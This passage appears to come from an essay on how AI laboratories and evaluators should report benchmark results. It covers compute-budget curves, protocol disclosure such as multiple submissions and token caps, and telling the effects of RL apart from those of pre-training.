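Brown asks for performance curves, and for benchmarks and safety frameworks that allow for realistic heavy use of compute. McFadyen and colleagues also ask for curves, and they want evaluators to state the full protocol and compare generations of models over the same wide range of budgets.

Their results show why the protocol belongs in the report. Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the latter, further submissions added 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when it didn't. These gains are as large as many of the gaps between successive models. Even a careful protocol can set limits that readers may not notice. In this study, every model could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens in a single call, even when it had millions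 for the whole task. The curves therefore show the value of working longer on a task more than the value of thinking longer before each step.

If every laboratory followed these proposals, outsiders could see the gap between two models at any shared budget. For two reasoning models, they would have all four scores and could calculate the interaction. Old models without a reasoning mode would still have no meaningful score at long budgets.

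The curves would not show what caused the gap. Two companies could publish identical pairs of curves even if one had doubled its pre-training and the other had multiplied its RL by a hundred. For readers to tell these cases apart, a company would also have to publish the starting model's curve, the ratio of RL to pre-training compute, whether the token count includes parallel attempts, and the spread of task lengths in training, not just the longest.

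Laboratories could give evaluators some of this without publishing it. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of its Mythos Preview model before the study by McFadyen and colleagues, and the later checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. An evaluator with such access could test checkpoints from before and after a model's RL at the same budgets and publish only the difference.
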